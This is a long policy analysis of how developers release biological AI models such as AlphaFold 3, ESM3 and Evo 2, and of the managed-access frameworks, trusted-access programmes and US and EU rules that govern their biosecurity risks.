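Assessors could fill the first of these gaps by reassessing models as other tools improve. Pannu and colleagues recommend that developers and governments update their risk thresholds regularly, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* also treats a capability's risk as changing with its context. For a model with open weights, a new assessment comes too late to change the release, but governments and makers of synthetic DNA can still use the findings.

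## How have developers chosen to release these models?

Even if a developer can assess how dangerous a model is, it still has to decide who gets the model and in what form. Those decisions differed considerably across five prominent releases, even within one company. Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome. EvolutionaryScale, a start-up founded by former Meta researchers, made the protein design model ESM3, and the Arc Institute and its partners made Evo 2.

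| Model and date | What outsiders received | Who could use it | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2, July 2021 | Code, weights and a database of predictions | Anyone, but no commercial use of the weights until January 2022 | Wide scientific benefit, with little added risk |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | A web server | Non-commercial users, with a daily limit | Access for scientists without harming a sister company's drug business |
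| ESM3, June 2024 | A small version to download, larger ones through an API | Non-commercial researchers for the download, approved users for the API | Open research, with some data left out for safety |
| AlphaFold 3, November 2024 | Code to download, weights on application | Non-commercial researchers | Letting researchers check and extend the work |
| Evo 2, February 2025 | Code, weights and training data | Anyone | Open science, with some data left out for safety |
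| AlphaGenome, June 2025 | An API | Non-commercial researchers | An early preview, with the model to follow |
| AlphaGenome, January 2026 | Code and weights | Non-commercial researchers | Wider research use |

AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome both began as hosted services and became downloadable six or seven months later. Starting with a server lets the developer watch how people use the model while it can still change or withdraw access. But Google DeepMind promised to release AlphaFold 3's weights less than a week after opening the server, so that decision can't have relied much on how people were using the model.

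EvolutionaryScale restricted ESM3 in two ways. It released a version with 1.4 billion parameters (learned numbers) for download but kept the largest version, with 98 billion, on its own servers. It also removed viral proteins from the smaller model's training data. Keeping the largest version back gave the company something to sell and more control over misuse, so either motive could explain that decision. Removing viral proteins was probably a safety measure, since it made the model worse for some legitimate users and had no obvious commercial benefit.

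### The protest over AlphaFold 3

*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without the model's code. The paper described the method in detail, but readers could try the model only on Google DeepMind's server, which at first allowed ten predictions a day and accepted a limited set of small molecules. More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter to the journal, arguing that other researchers could not properly test the paper's claims or build on them, and that *Nature* had broken its own policy on sharing code. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper and helped write the letter, said he had asked for the code and never received it. *Nature* replied in an editorial that the private sector pays for most of the world's research and development, and that journals should encourage companies to submit their work for peer review.

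Google DeepMind's public explanation for withholding the weights was mainly commercial. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its scientific research, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic Labs' ability to pursue drug discovery. The company's safety assessment, published the same month, had found no material added risk compared with other structure predictors. That assessment accompanied a hosted release, so it doesn't rule out safety concerns about the weights, but it is little evidence that safety was the main reason for withholding them.

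The terms of use also suggest a commercial motive. A ban on commercial use excludes drug companies, which are easy to identify and usually have safety and legal compliance staff, but it doesn't exclude a university researcher with bad intentions. The application form for the weights and the identifier in each file could serve commercial or safety purposes, since they help Google trace a leak to a competitor as well as to someone dangerous.

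Carter and Butchello interviewed people who had set up or considered managed access for biological tools and data, and found that biosecurity was often only one consideration, alongside commercial interests, licences and rules on sharing data. A restriction adopted for commercial reasons can still reduce misuse, but a company has reason to drop it once the product stops being valuable, even if the danger remains. Scientists who suspect that a company is using safety as an excuse may also be less willing to accept restrictions that are needed.

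### How soon others rebuilt it

Independent groups produced models comparable to AlphaFold 3 in about four months. The Chinese company Baidu released its version, HelixFold3, in August 2024. In September, the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 and reported that it was right 77% of the time on a standard test of how drug-like molecules fit into proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. Google released AlphaFold 3's code and weights on 11 November. Six days later, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 under a licence that allows commercial use.

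The same thing had happened with AlphaFold 2. Google DeepMind outlined its method at a scientific meeting in late 2020 but did not publish the details for more than seven months. In the meantime, a group at the University of Washington used the outline and its own ideas to build RoseTTAFold, the structure predictor that later became the basis of RFdiffusion. The two groups published on the same day in July 2021.

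Withholding AlphaFold 3's weights therefore delayed open access by months and gave other developers a reason to build versions with fewer restrictions. A few months' lead may have been useful to a company protecting a drug business, but the delay would have done little to prevent misuse unless somebody had used the time to strengthen other defences.

These rebuilds may have been unusually quick. Structure prediction attracts well-funded competitors because it has great commercial value, and the main training data are in a public archive. A model trained on private measurements would probably take longer to reproduce. Carter and Butchello note that a developer with unpublished training data can restrict access to the model by restricting access to the data, even if it publishes the code.

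### Leaving data out

The Arc Institute and its partners gave up control over copies of Evo 2, but they tried to make every copy less useful for harm by leaving hazardous data out of the model's training set, a method called data exclusion. A genome model learns which sequences are likely to work by training on large numbers of real ones. If it was not trained on a particular kind of virus, it should be worse at predicting which changes would leave that virus working.

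The developers left out viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. According to *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), the finished model was poor at predicting how well variants of human viruses would function. ESM3 also did noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks because EvolutionaryScale had excluded viral proteins from its training data.

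Data exclusion is attractive for open models because the protection is in the weights, so every copy has it. However, the developer has to decide what to exclude before training, when it knows least about what the model will be able to do. Exclusion also hurts legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher gets a model with little information about the virus they are trying to stop. Later tests cited by Bloomfield and colleagues found that data exclusion is insufficient on its own.

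A developer that excludes a dangerous dataset cannot stop others from training on it. If nine developers exclude it and a tenth does not, a model trained on it will still exist, which is a reason to control some data at the source.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4, for data about pathogens. They sort each type of data by how much it could be expected to help an AI model gain a dangerous capability, with stricter controls at higher levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The names imitate laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems are otherwise unconnected, so data at a given level need not come from a laboratory at the same level.

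The proposal mainly covers new data that AI developers cannot yet generally obtain. The lighter controls include confirming who a user is, recording what they access and limiting how much they can download. For especially sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, which are secure computer systems where approved scientists run programs on the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Medical researchers already use such systems, including OpenSAFELY in England, to study patient records. If a scientist trained a model on highly hazardous data inside one, the weights would have to stay there too, so choosing that data would also determine how the developer could release the model.

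Bloomfield and colleagues want the restricted categories of data to be narrow and clearly defined, because open data speed up research and make results easier to check. They also argue that controlling the most dangerous data would make it less worrying to release models openly. Developers could then share more models, which may appeal to scientists who objected to AlphaFold 3's restrictions. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, the 1975 meeting where biologists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA.

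The framework assumes that a model needs closely related data to gain a dangerous capability. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this may be wrong, because some existing models have already gained capabilities from more ordinary data than the framework predicts. If larger models can gain dangerous capabilities from data at the unrestricted level, the levels will have to change. Bloomfield and colleagues call their categories preliminary and want researchers to test them by training models with and without particular datasets.

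Outbreaks present another difficulty because scientists need to share data quickly when a disease is spreading. The proposal would therefore lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Turner calls this a genuine tension. Data made public during an emergency will stay public afterwards, so the exception could permanently remove protection from data about pathogens that have already caused outbreaks. Even so, the people treating patients would probably be right to share.

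### A framework for managed access

Controls on data leave open the question of who should be able to use the finished model. The framework that Carter and Butchello published in January 2026 links the answer to how risky the model is and what form of access the user wants. They based it on six case-study interviews, 15 further interviews and a workshop. It has four risk levels:

| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
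|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

API access to a model has the same conditions as downloading a model one level lower, except at the lowest level, where neither has any. The developer can be less strict with API access because it can watch how people use the model and stop them. With a download, it has to rely more on choosing the right people at the start.

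Developers choose a level by first considering how much their model could help with a list of misuse scenarios, which Carter and Butchello adapted from the Global Risk Index. They then consider features that could raise the level, such as training on new experimental data that others don't have, producing working designs unlike anything in nature, and performing well across many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full risk assessment with outside experts but recognise that many developers cannot get one.

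The framework's example of a level 1 tool is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules. AlphaFold 3 does more than that, but it is similar enough to suggest that Google's restrictions may have gone beyond what the framework would require for safety. The level 2 example is a broad biological foundation model that nobody has validated by experiment, which sounds much like Evo 2. Under the framework, anyone could use such a model through an API, but only identifiable, legitimate users could download it. The Arc Institute let everyone download Evo 2. It could argue that excluding certain data from training had reduced the risk to level 1, and the framework has no precise way to determine whether it did.

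A model can also become riskier by the framework's criteria after release, even if its weights stay the same. Carter and Butchello say a model may warrant a higher level if experiments have validated its novel designs, and researchers have made working viruses from Evo designs. They also recommend revisiting the method for assigning levels over time. If a hosted model's rating rose, its developer could check users more carefully, but a higher rating would come too late to restrict existing copies of Evo 2.

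### Deciding who is a legitimate user

The checks become more demanding at each level. At level 2, the developer confirms a person's email address or phone number and looks for a connection to a suitable institution or group. At level 3, it might also hold a video call or inspect a government ID, then look for publications or other signs that the person belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, it checks the project itself, for example by asking for grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows about the work.

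Carter and Butchello borrowed this approach from companies that make synthetic DNA, which already check their customers. For the riskiest orders, those companies often also ask for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer. This extra step makes sense for them because they ship physical material, whereas a model produces only a computer file. Carter and Butchello suggest additional oversight for models that come connected to laboratory robots.

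Even an accurate check can turn away many more honest users than dangerous ones, because so few users are dangerous. Suppose 20,000 people apply for a model and two of them intend harm. A check that stops 90% of dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of legitimate ones would stop one or two dangerous people and turn away about 1,000 scientists. The best argument for tiers instead of one rule for every model is that such a check could be justified for a model that might help start a pandemic but would be far too restrictive for one that predicts which proteins stick together.

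The 1,000 scientists would not be a random sample either. Carter and Butchello report that tests of legitimacy tend to favour well-known, well-funded institutions, which also seem to have gained most from AlphaFold, over new or poor ones, particularly in the Global South. Their interviewees suggested flexible criteria, human judgement rather than automatic checks alone, and free or cheap access for everyone who qualifies. One pointed out that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will attract intimidation or funding cuts.

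Offering the model through an API can offset some of this unfairness because people who lack the computers or skill to run a downloaded model can still use it. API access is enough for people who only want predictions. Researchers who want to inspect the weights or change the model need more access, although some APIs let users retrain a model on their own data.

The case for managed access mainly lacks evidence that it works. The framework rests on expert judgement and experience in related fields, and nobody has measured how many people with bad intentions its checks would stop. A determined person at a respectable institution could pass most of these checks. Managed access does reliably provide a record of who asked for the model, which could help investigators later.

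### Who would pay for it

Turner thinks the framework is very good but overlooks academics' incentives. He serves on academic promotion committees, which reward publications, open code and open weights. It took years to persuade these committees to value software at all, and most would not yet count a managed release as a comparable achievement. A scientist who hosts a model for vetted users would also have to keep paying for computers and maintenance long after the paper came out. Turner therefore doubts that academic laboratories, where he says most of the latest model development takes place, will widely adopt the recommendations.

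In Carter and Butchello's interviews, small organisations mentioned the cost of cloud computing, legal fees for licences and staff time to check each applicant. Universities with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even a simple registration system. Most scientific journals and many funders also require open data and tools, so a researcher who restricts a model may find it harder to publish.

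The framework partly addresses Turner's point, although it was published a month earlier. It recommends that funders provide free or cheap computing to developers who follow suitable access procedures, and pay for shared platforms that would check users for many laboratories. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international organisation that funds vaccine development, has already committed to a platform for its own biological AI tools. US national laboratories told Carter and Butchello that they had the staff and computers to host even very large models, though some foreign scientists might not trust a platform run by the US government.

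For lower-risk models, the cost may be small. Hugging Face, where many people downloaded Evo 2, already lets developers require users to register and accept a licence before downloading a model. That would cover part of level 2 of the framework without the laboratory having to host anything. Outside funding matters most at levels 3 and 4, because people have to examine applications. Carter and Butchello expect relatively few models to fall into those levels.

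Money alone would not change how committees decide on promotions. Carter and Butchello suggest that the code alone may be enough to judge a developer's contribution, so a scientist could publish the code and restrict the weights, at least for a model that others could not easily rebuild. Journals may have more influence, because academics need them for their careers. *Science* has published a Microsoft-led study of weaknesses in synthesis screening, and an independent biosecurity organisation provides tiered access to the study's sensitive data and tools. If more journals treated such arrangements as equivalent to open release, promotion committees might eventually do the same. Turner's objection about incentives still seems largely unanswered.

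### Trusted access at the large AI companies

Several of the largest AI companies, which have money that university laboratories lack, set up or expanded managed access for biology in 2026. They mostly apply it to general-purpose LLMs or science-specialised versions of them. Any user can get ordinary help, while approved organisations get a more capable model or one that refuses fewer requests.

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), to get access an organisation must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have its own controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved users in a secure environment. The company first offered access to business customers in the United States, then extended it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September.

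A separate programme covers OpenAI's mainline models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and show that the proposed work fits their institution's mission. They may use the models only for the purposes in their application and must report suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend them without a refund. These terms are at least as strict as Carter and Butchello's requirements for using a level 4 tool through an API. OpenAI also offers trusted access to partners building defences against biological threats, as its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes.

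Anthropic took a more restrictive approach at first. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked, meaning the system passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its tests showed the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. The company knew the broad block would frustrate legitimate users, but developing more precise filters first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. An update in August reduced the blocks by about 85%, mostly by allowing everyday medical and educational questions. Professional work in fields such as virology and molecular design remained blocked.

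Harmless and harmful research can look alike. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on the toxic components of snake venom. A filter that checks only the request may be unable to tell a drug developer from someone imitating one, so the company has to learn more about the person asking. OpenAI similarly admits on its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* page that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

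In September, Anthropic released the same model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users in biology and cybersecurity. *Made with Fable 5.1* says Anthropic developed the biology programme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, with the US government and had enrolled its first participants. EvolutionaryScale instead gave the public a smaller model. Anthropic can change a user's access without training a new model, but the protection depends on its filters working and on nobody stealing the weights. Anthropic has since made a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.2, available to vetted organisations through its verification programmes.

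Unvetted scientists appear to be missing a substantial capability. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source protein design tools, nearly half of its designs across 12 targets bound successfully in outside laboratory tests. The company says the typical rate is 10–15%. The tools were already public, so restricting the LLM withholds only its skill in using them, and only while unrestricted models remain less capable.

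Anthropic's motives are somewhat easier to judge than Google DeepMind's were with AlphaFold 3. Anthropic accepted a commercial cost when it blocked professional biology, because paying customers could not use a product they wanted. But trusted access can also be good for business, because large drug companies are valuable customers and a vetted service may reassure them. OpenAI began charging its published prices for GPT-Rosalind in October.

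Google DeepMind is giving trusted researchers access to its latest AI systems to help design vaccines and other countermeasures. In July, it reported more than 15 partnerships over the previous year with governments, biosecurity organisations and research groups. Google DeepMind starts with partners it chooses, while OpenAI invites organisations to apply.

All these programmes are easiest to enter for people at established organisations. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only for a set of US organisations, although the company said it was working with the government to admit more partners in the US and abroad. A small laboratory outside the US could download Evo 2 on the day it was released but would have had to wait for Mythos 5.1, even if it had good reasons for wanting it.

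## What do governments require before a model is released?

Google DeepMind, EvolutionaryScale and the Arc Institute decided for themselves how to release their models, and developers of biological AI tools can largely still do so. Neither the United States nor the European Union clearly requires them to test a specialised model for misuse, or to get permission, before publishing its weights. A July 2026 US policy on dangerous biology leaves out most work done only on computers, and the EU's AI Act covers biological risk mainly from models that generate human language.

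### The US policy on high-risk research

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven listed ways and could seriously harm society. An independent body must review any project that might have such a result before a federal agency can fund it. Institutions and scientists who break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy is dated 20 July, but the White House released it on 28 July, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026).

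The policy replaced a 2024 policy on dual-use research and pathogens with pandemic potential, along with the oversight set up under policies from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The earlier system relied largely on lists of pathogens. Researchers must now consider what an experiment could lead to, whatever organism they use. Pannu and colleagues recommended a similar change for testing AI models.

Despite its breadth, the policy mostly doesn't cover a genome model that can write new viruses. Purely computational research, including building models and using them to design new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of ...". The policy applies once somebody proposes to make or alter a real organism from a computer design, if the result could meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function.

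Suppose a university team uses a federal grant to train a genome model and posts the weights online. When applying for the grant, the lead scientist had to state in writing that the project was not dangerous gain-of-function research, but posting the weights breaks no rule. If the team later wants federal money to build a virus designed with the model, and that virus might be more dangerous than a natural one, the work needs a review first. The same applies to any other federally funded laboratory that downloads the model for this purpose.

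The US government doesn't explain the exemption, but two reasons seem likely. The policy defines biological agents as organisms, toxins and infectious material, which excludes computer files. The administration also wants more AI in biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that biotechnology is a priority of the administration's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up American science with AI.

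The first reason is valid but limited. A design has no effect until somebody makes the molecule, but the funding ban affects only people who depend on federal money. The US government acknowledges that stopping this research nationwide would require new legislation.

The exception for entities of concern depends on who is involved and has little to do with what a model can do. Officials had until mid-November to list the foreign institutions and individuals it covers, and it also applies to research conducted in a "country of concern". Federal agencies may not fund life sciences research involving any of these entities or countries, even if the work is purely computational. A harmless protein model built partly at a listed foreign institute would therefore be ineligible for funding, while a riskier one built entirely in the United States would not. The restriction covers funding but not publication,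 so the listed institute could still download the American model's open weights.

The policy's only provision specifically about AI directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to convene a group of agencies to monitor advances where biology and AI meet. Most of the policy's other new bodies and procedures have deadlines of 90 to 180 days, but this group has no deadline and no stated power to require anything of developers. Its findings could still influence later versions of the policy, because the office must review the policy at least every four years and consider new technology. The field can change a lot between reviews, since AlphaFold 3, ESM3, Evo 2 and AlphaGenome all came out within two years.

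### The 2023 threshold and what came after it

An earlier US measure came closer to regulating specialised models. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report how they trained and tested their most powerful models. The usual threshold was 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations, during training. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, it was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The largest version of ESM3, which took about 10²⁴ operations to train, would have exceeded only the lower threshold.

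The order required companies to report, but not to get permission before releasing a model. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Manlangit and colleagues say the order that replaced it shifted US policy away from managing biosecurity risks and towards removing regulatory barriers. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that no federal legislation had established broad authority to regulate AI. It also found that the only overarching federal biosecurity rules with enforceable legal penalties were those on certain dangerous organisms and toxins.

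State laws mostly cover much larger models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 90 times what the largest ESM3 model required. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A university laboratory has neither that much computing power nor that much revenue. Google has both, but the duties would apply to its models on the scale of Gemini, not to AlphaGenome, which is far smaller.

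The federal government's voluntary testing framework also seems aimed at general-purpose models. *Lawfare*'s *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that a June executive order called for giving the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details, so outsiders can't confirm whether the framework includes any specialised models.

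The word "voluntary" may also understate the government's power over developers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The same order would have had little effect on a model with open weights.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has the strictest rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable LLMs. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents among the risks providers must address. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties, including through fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers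 can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other adequate means.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes two ways a general-purpose model can be classified as posing systemic risk. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, although the provider can argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a provider from the systemic-risk duties.

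The rules leave companies a lot of freedom in how they carry out these duties. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, makes three criticisms of the result:

- Companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes their biological risk evaluations hard to compare.
- Evaluations have concentrated on the standard public version of a model, with less consistent attention to versions offered through trusted access.
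- Regulators can see little of how companies monitor, escalate and respond to signs of biological risk, before or after release.

The second criticism has become more important as companies have expanded trusted access. Vetted biologists get versions with looser safeguards, so an evaluation of the public version may not show how much help these biologists could get. GovAI recommends that companies evaluate the trusted-access versions separately, report uplift in a standard format, and state in advance what they will do when a model reaches each capability threshold.

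GovAI knows this system well but isn't independent of it, because it belongs to the consortium that won a contract to help the AI Office monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (SecureBio, 2026). GovAI's criticisms still seem fair, especially the first. If one company measures its model against a search engine and another against last year's LLM, a regulator can't tell which model gives more help.

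### Whether a biology model is "general-purpose"

These duties apply only to general-purpose models, and it is doubtful that a protein or genome model is one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test under which a model must have been trained with more than 10²³ operations and be able to generate language, or images or video from text. A July update from the law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News* (2026), still describes a test of this kind as current.

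Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that the Commission could apply the law to biology models without changing it. Hopkins, a health security specialist at Johns Hopkins University, points out that the guidelines don't specify human language, and that ESM3 reads and writes sequences of amino acids much as an LLM reads and writes words. Alternatively, the Commission could use an exception for models that fail the test but still perform a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 handles the sequence, structure and function of proteins, and Hopkins thinks this range may be wide enough.

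Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) want the same outcome but conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3 "does not appear to be meaningfully regulated by the Act". The guidelines single out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which suggests that "language" means human language. Their examples of models too narrow to count include those trained specifically to model the weather or physical systems.

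Qureshi and colleagues probably interpret the guidelines better, but the Act is less clear. It suggests that models should count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on large amounts of data, and the smallest ESM3 model has 1.4 billion parameters. An annex on identifying systemic risk mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, so legislators evidently had biology in mind, although an LLM that also processes DNA would fit that wording. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

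If protein sequences count as language, the EU's computing threshold may still exclude the smallest version of ESM3, which anyone can download for non-commercial research and EvolutionaryScale can no longer recall. It would probably cover the largest version, which the company keeps on its own servers. Qureshi and colleagues give 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations as the figure for the smallest version, but Hopkins gives about the same figure for the largest, which is much more plausible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each unit of data. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion units, which comes to about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations, or a fifteenth of the threshold.

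Classifying a biology model as general-purpose would also achieve little by itself. Developers of most general-purpose models mainly have to document the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, and they can skip most of the documentation if they release the model openly. To require any work on biosecurity, the Commission would have to designate the model as posing a systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues recommend that it do so for ESM3 and revise its guidelines. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model even if it is not general-purpose. This would be the most direct solution, but the legislation would take years.

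Developers who adapt an LLM to biology can avoid the rules in a different way. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For an LLM trained with 10²⁵ operations, a developer could use up to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ on biological training, three times what it took to train the largest ESM3 model, without taking on those duties. The original provider would still have duties, but it might not know that the new version existed.

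### The proposed Biotech Act

A separate EU proposal would avoid the argument about what counts as general-purpose. The European Commission proposed the *European Biotech Act* (2025) in December 2025, mainly to make the EU's biotechnology industry more competitive, but the act also includes measures against misuse. According to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case, an independent advisory group would monitor the capabilities and risks of "AI models in biological applications". The Commission would have to watch for "biological systemic risk" from these models and propose ways to reduce it. An alert about a model would trigger measures by the Commission and member states.

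This fits specialised models better because it depends on what a model is used for, not on whether it generates language. According to White & Case, though, the AI provisions mostly assign tasks to officials. The detailed obligations for businesses, backed by large fines, cover sales of listed biotechnology products and DNA-making equipment. The Commission might contact a developer after an alert, but the developer would not have to submit a model for testing before release.

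The proposal was also still far from adoption in mid-2026. The EU's health ministers held their first policy debate on it only on 16 June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

### Duties that continue after release

A rule that applies only before release will miss a risk that develops later, for example when LLM agents make an old model easier to use. Several of these rules also impose duties after release, but those duties rarely apply to the developer of a specialised model.

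| Rule | Duties after release | Would they cover a specialised biology model? |
|---|---|---|
| US research policy | Scientists must keep checking federally funded experiments, and stop and report within 24 hours if one may be dangerous gain-of-function | Only when a laboratory acts on the model's output |
| California and New York laws | Developers must report critical safety incidents | No |
| EU AI Act | Providers must track and report serious incidents and possible remedies | Only if it counts as general-purpose and the Commission designates it |
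| Proposed EU Biotech Act | Officials must monitor models and respond to alerts | Yes, but most of the work would fall to officials |

The US policy exempts computational work, but it can still address delayed harms because it covers the experiment, regardless of the model's age. A federally funded laboratory that wanted to build a dangerous virus in 2031 would need the same review whether the design came from Evo 2 or from a model released that week. The policy's main weakness is that it relies on federal funding, which someone planning deliberate harm is unlikely to seek.

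Under the AI Act, the Commission could also designate a model years after its release, because nothing in the designation process requires it to act beforehand. If EvolutionaryScale's largest model counted as general-purpose and turned out to be dangerous in 2029, the Commission could designate it, and the company could restrict it on its servers. The same decision about Evo 2 would require the Arc Institute to reduce a risk from copies it can't control. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025, and both of these developers released their models before that date.

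No rule in force requires developers of specialised models to reassess them when other tools improve. Incident reports are only a partial substitute, because someone must first notice an incident and connect it to the model. GovAI recommends that providers set up monitoring and incident reporting for biological risk, which suggests that reporting needs improvement even for LLMs, whose providers can see how people use them.

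### The case for regulation, and whom it would miss

The main argument for regulating specialised models is that current rules may be strictest about the wrong models. Hopkins argues that LLMs mostly raise the number of people who could carry out a biological attack, while specialised models could make the worst attacks or accidents far more destructive. Specialised models are also more often open than LLMs, and few have any safeguards.

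Researchers have been asking for rules for some time. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reported on a *Science* article by Cicero and colleagues, who wanted governments to evaluate models before release if developers had trained them on large amounts of biological data or on especially sensitive data. The researchers thought such a narrow rule could reduce the risks without hampering academic freedom.

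Requiring everyone to assess their models before release might also help scientists who want to be careful. Turner worried that academic promotion committees reward open weights over caution, but nobody would lose credit for doing an assessment that everyone had to do.

The evidence that existing specialised models are dangerous enough to need such requirements is weaker. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they call these ratings subjective and have no measurements to support them. They also analyse the small open version of the model, and EvolutionaryScale had removed viral proteins from its training data.

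Most developers of these models are academics, who have little revenue and whose models may need little computation, so the usual ways of limiting a law to important cases would exclude them. The AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Hopkins cites this exemption to reassure people who fear that regulation would stifle academic work, but thinks it too narrow to cover the largest version of ESM3, which is a commercial product. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit, would have a better claim to the exemption for Evo 2, one of the open models that worry Hopkins. An exemption broad enough to reassure academics would also cover many of the relevant models, but narrowing it would require small laboratories to carry out evaluations they can't afford.

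A law that covered every biological AI tool would reach the academics, but it would impose a heavy burden, since only about 1% of the tools in the Global Risk Index's survey are known to belong in its red category. Controls on hazardous data, like those Crook and Pannu (2026) discuss, would be more selective and would apply equally to small laboratories and large companies, but they would not help with data that are already public.

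The US government could also reach universities through research funding. US scientists already have to state in writing whether a proposed project is dangerous gain-of-function research, and their institutions must set up expert committees to review doubtful cases. The government could use the same system for models by requiring a short risk assessment from anyone who trains one with federal money. This would cover federally funded American developers who fall below revenue and computing thresholds, but not a privately funded start-up such as EvolutionaryScale. Such a company is easier to reach through rules on commercial products, like the EU's.

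The timing of a review would matter, because a scientist applying for a grant can't know what an untrained model will be able to do. For experiments, the July policy requires researchers to keep checking the risk as the work proceeds and to stop if it grows. For a model, the most important check would come after training, when the developer can test what it does, and before anyone posts the weights.

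## How well can such harms be foreseen?

Even a well-timed review can test a model only for dangers that someone has already thought of. To look further ahead, researchers and governments regularly survey the field, rehearse imaginary crises, ask experts for numerical estimates and run forecasting tournaments. Forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI models would improve, but they overestimated how much the models of 2025 would help beginners in a laboratory. Forecasts of harm itself are much harder to check because the events are rare.

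### Surveying the field

Horizon scanning is a regular search for early signs of change. The Nuclear Threat Initiative publishes a scan of AI and the life sciences every six months, as described in *AIxBio Horizon Scans*. Its researchers read papers, model evaluations and company announcements, consult 10 to 20 experts, and send a draft to a working group for review. Each scan covers what the tools can do now, what they may be able to do within about three years, and which policy questions are likely to follow.

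The first was Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, which drew on conversations with 21 experts in late 2025. Teran predicted that AI agents would work much better with biological tools within 6 to 18 months, but that agents for designing new proteins might lag behind. The prediction about biological tools was right, but the one about protein design was too cautious, given how well GPT-5.6 Sol handled that task in SecureBio's June 2026 tests. Teran mostly calls developments likely without giving probabilities, so nobody can score the scans as probability forecasts.

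For the second scan, Teran stopped gathering material at the start of April 2026 and concluded that the field was developing "largely as expected". Later that month, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and Teran added a section on "step-changes" in what LLMs could do. Some experts had noticed a pause in efforts to connect LLMs to outside biological tools, but on 16 April OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind with such connections.

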